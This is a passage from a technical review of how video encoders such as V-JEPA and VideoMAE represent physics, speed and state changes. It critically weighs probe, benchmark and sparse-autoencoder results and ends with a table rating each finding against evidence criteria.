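The share of the squared shift that is common to all clips equals 1 if they all shift by the same vector. It was 0.0016 for SigLIP, and 0.080 and 0.167 for the smaller and larger versions of V-JEPA 2.1. V-JEPA therefore has a common direction for speed, but even in the larger version about five sixths of the squared shift differs from clip to clip.

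*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) compares V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAE-v2 and VideoPrism, which combines video-text training with masked prediction, using the same encoder size and kind of probe for all four. When the researchers played videos backwards, classifiers on V-JEPA were the most likely to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. V-JEPA scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAE-v2 on this measure and nine times as high as VideoPrism.

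Their results also show that geometric evidence can mislead, because an encoding can barely move while losing nearly everything a classifier needs. With most of a video's patches missing, VideoPrism's activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1 kept 46.1%.

Alrasheed and colleagues also attached the same type of predictor and planner to each encoder in a simulated object-handling task. Only the V-JEPA encoders led to near-complete success. Differences in training data could explain some of the gap, but the original V-JEPA closely matched V-JEPA 2 on the robustness tests after training on about a tenth as much data. As with the language model, success shows that a newly trained component can use the encoding.

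Video models do worse on harder physics benchmarks. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) uses IntPhys2, where each scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A model gets a scene right only if it scores both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scoring would get one scene in six right, or 16.7%.

| Model | IntPhys2 scenes, linear probe | IntPhys2 scenes, attentive probe | MVP pairs, linear probe | MVP pairs, attentive probe |
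|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 51.0% | 56.9% | 48.7% | 94.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 41.2% | 58.8% | 47.3% | 93.3% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% | 93.7% |
| VideoMAE | 35.3% | 58.8% | 37.5% | 92.0% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 47.1% | 15.7% | 38.6% | 91.1% |

MVP consists of pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, and a model must answer both correctly. The large gap between the linear and attentive probes on MVP suggests either that the encoders hold the answer in a form a linear probe cannot decode, or that the attentive probe computes much of the answer itself. Punzo and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA has the most accessible physics information. On IntPhys2, however, V-JEPA 2.1 led VideoMAE by four scenes in a test set of only 51. The researchers suspect that unstable training caused VideoMAE-v2's score of 15.7%.

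In control tests, shuffling the frames reduced the MVP scores of a small non-linear probe by 39 to 61%, and repeating a single frame reduced them by 86 to 100%. On IntPhys2, shuffling had no effect on V-JEPA's attentive probe or V-JEPA 2.1's linear probe, so those two probes must have relied on cues that do not depend on the order of events, rather than on trajectories.

*What, Where, and How*, by Musa, Forghani and colleagues including Joseph, found V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 near chance on intuitive physics. The conflict with Joseph's other results most likely comes from differences in benchmarks and probes. Punzo and colleagues' linear probes on the V-JEPA models classified about 59% of individual IntPhys2 clips correctly, compared with 85 to 95% on the original IntPhys. Researchers who claim that V-JEPA 2 encodes physical plausibility therefore need to name the test they used.

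Both models encoded camera motion, most clearly at 60 to 70% of their depth, where the area under the ROC curve was above 0.9. Musa and colleagues add that a video's activations follow smooth, low-dimensional paths over time. Many networks would produce such paths because neighbouring frames look alike. Even random walks form arcs in principal-component plots.

### Discrete symbols and state changes

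Methods that don't use labels might find structure that nobody thought to probe for. Liu sorted V-JEPA 2's activations into eight symbols, five of which were used regularly, and compared how often each symbol occurred in pairs of actions chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or the timing of motion. The frequencies differed in all three comparisons ($p < 10^{-4}$).

The differences were small, with the symbols providing between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the action. A choice between two actions contains at most 1 bit, so this is about 4 to 12% of the maximum, though Liu compares it with the 3-bit maximum for eight symbols. An association of 0.036 bits reaches $p < 10^{-4}$ with roughly 500 independent observations, so a $p$-value that low does not show a strong association. Whole action categories also differ in background, camera angle and objects, and Liu's baseline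 of Gaussian noise cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of physics.

Liu interprets the overlap between actions as a sign that V-JEPA 2 has a common core of physical structure. A simpler explanation is that a few clusters capture the largest differences among activations, and the differences between these actions account for little of the variance.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries to study first-person videos in which an object may change state, for example by being cut or opened. A linear classifier on the entries reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.751, compared with 0.702 for one on V-JEPA 2's own activations. The autoencoder gave the classifier 16 times as many inputs, and the result comes from one data split, so the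 gain may have little to do with finding better units.

Tjitrahardja examined five clips for each of the ten entries whose activity rose most around the moment of change, and described five of the entries. The other five remained ambiguous. The clearest entry was active when a hand repositioned an object. Nobody tested whether the descriptions predict activity on new clips, a test that automatic interpretation requires.

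The timing evidence for them is weak. The strongest correlation between an entry's peak and the moment of change was 0.15, with $p = 1.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Since this was the best of 16,384 entries, the p-value corrected for multiple comparisons is about 0.03. Tjitrahardja takes the weak correlations as evidence that the entries do not just respond to a fixed position in the clip. But an entry that always peaked halfway through the clip would also have no correlation with the moment of change, and the change happened near the middle on average.

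### The findings against the criteria

The table rates each finding by the evidence reported for it. "Used" means used by the video model itself, not by a language model or planner trained on top of it. For "learned", a rise with depth, a comparison with other encoders or a test on shuffled frames counts as partial evidence, because none of them can replace a comparison with a network that has random weights. The table has no column for encodings shared between modalities because no study tested the video model for them.

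| Finding | Decodable | High variance | Described in words | Definite shape | Used | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's direction in V-JEPA 2, probes and steering | Met | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Untested | Partly met |
| Possible or impossible events on IntPhys, V-JEPA 2 | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly met |
| Direction subspace with a 43-fold ablation effect | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Untested |
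| Plausibility direction in VideoMAE | Weakly met | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Doubtful |
| Playback speed in V-JEPA 2.1 | Met | Partly met (16.6% of squared length) | Untested | Partly met | Untested | Partly met |
| Direction of time in V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly met |
| Plausibility on IntPhys2 | Depends on the probe | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Fails for two probes |
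| Plausibility on MVP | Mainly with strong probes | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly met |
| Camera motion in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 | Met | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Untested | Untested |
| Eight symbols from V-JEPA 2 | Weakly met | Fails | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Sparse features for changes of state | Met | Untested | Partly met | Untested | Untested | Untested |
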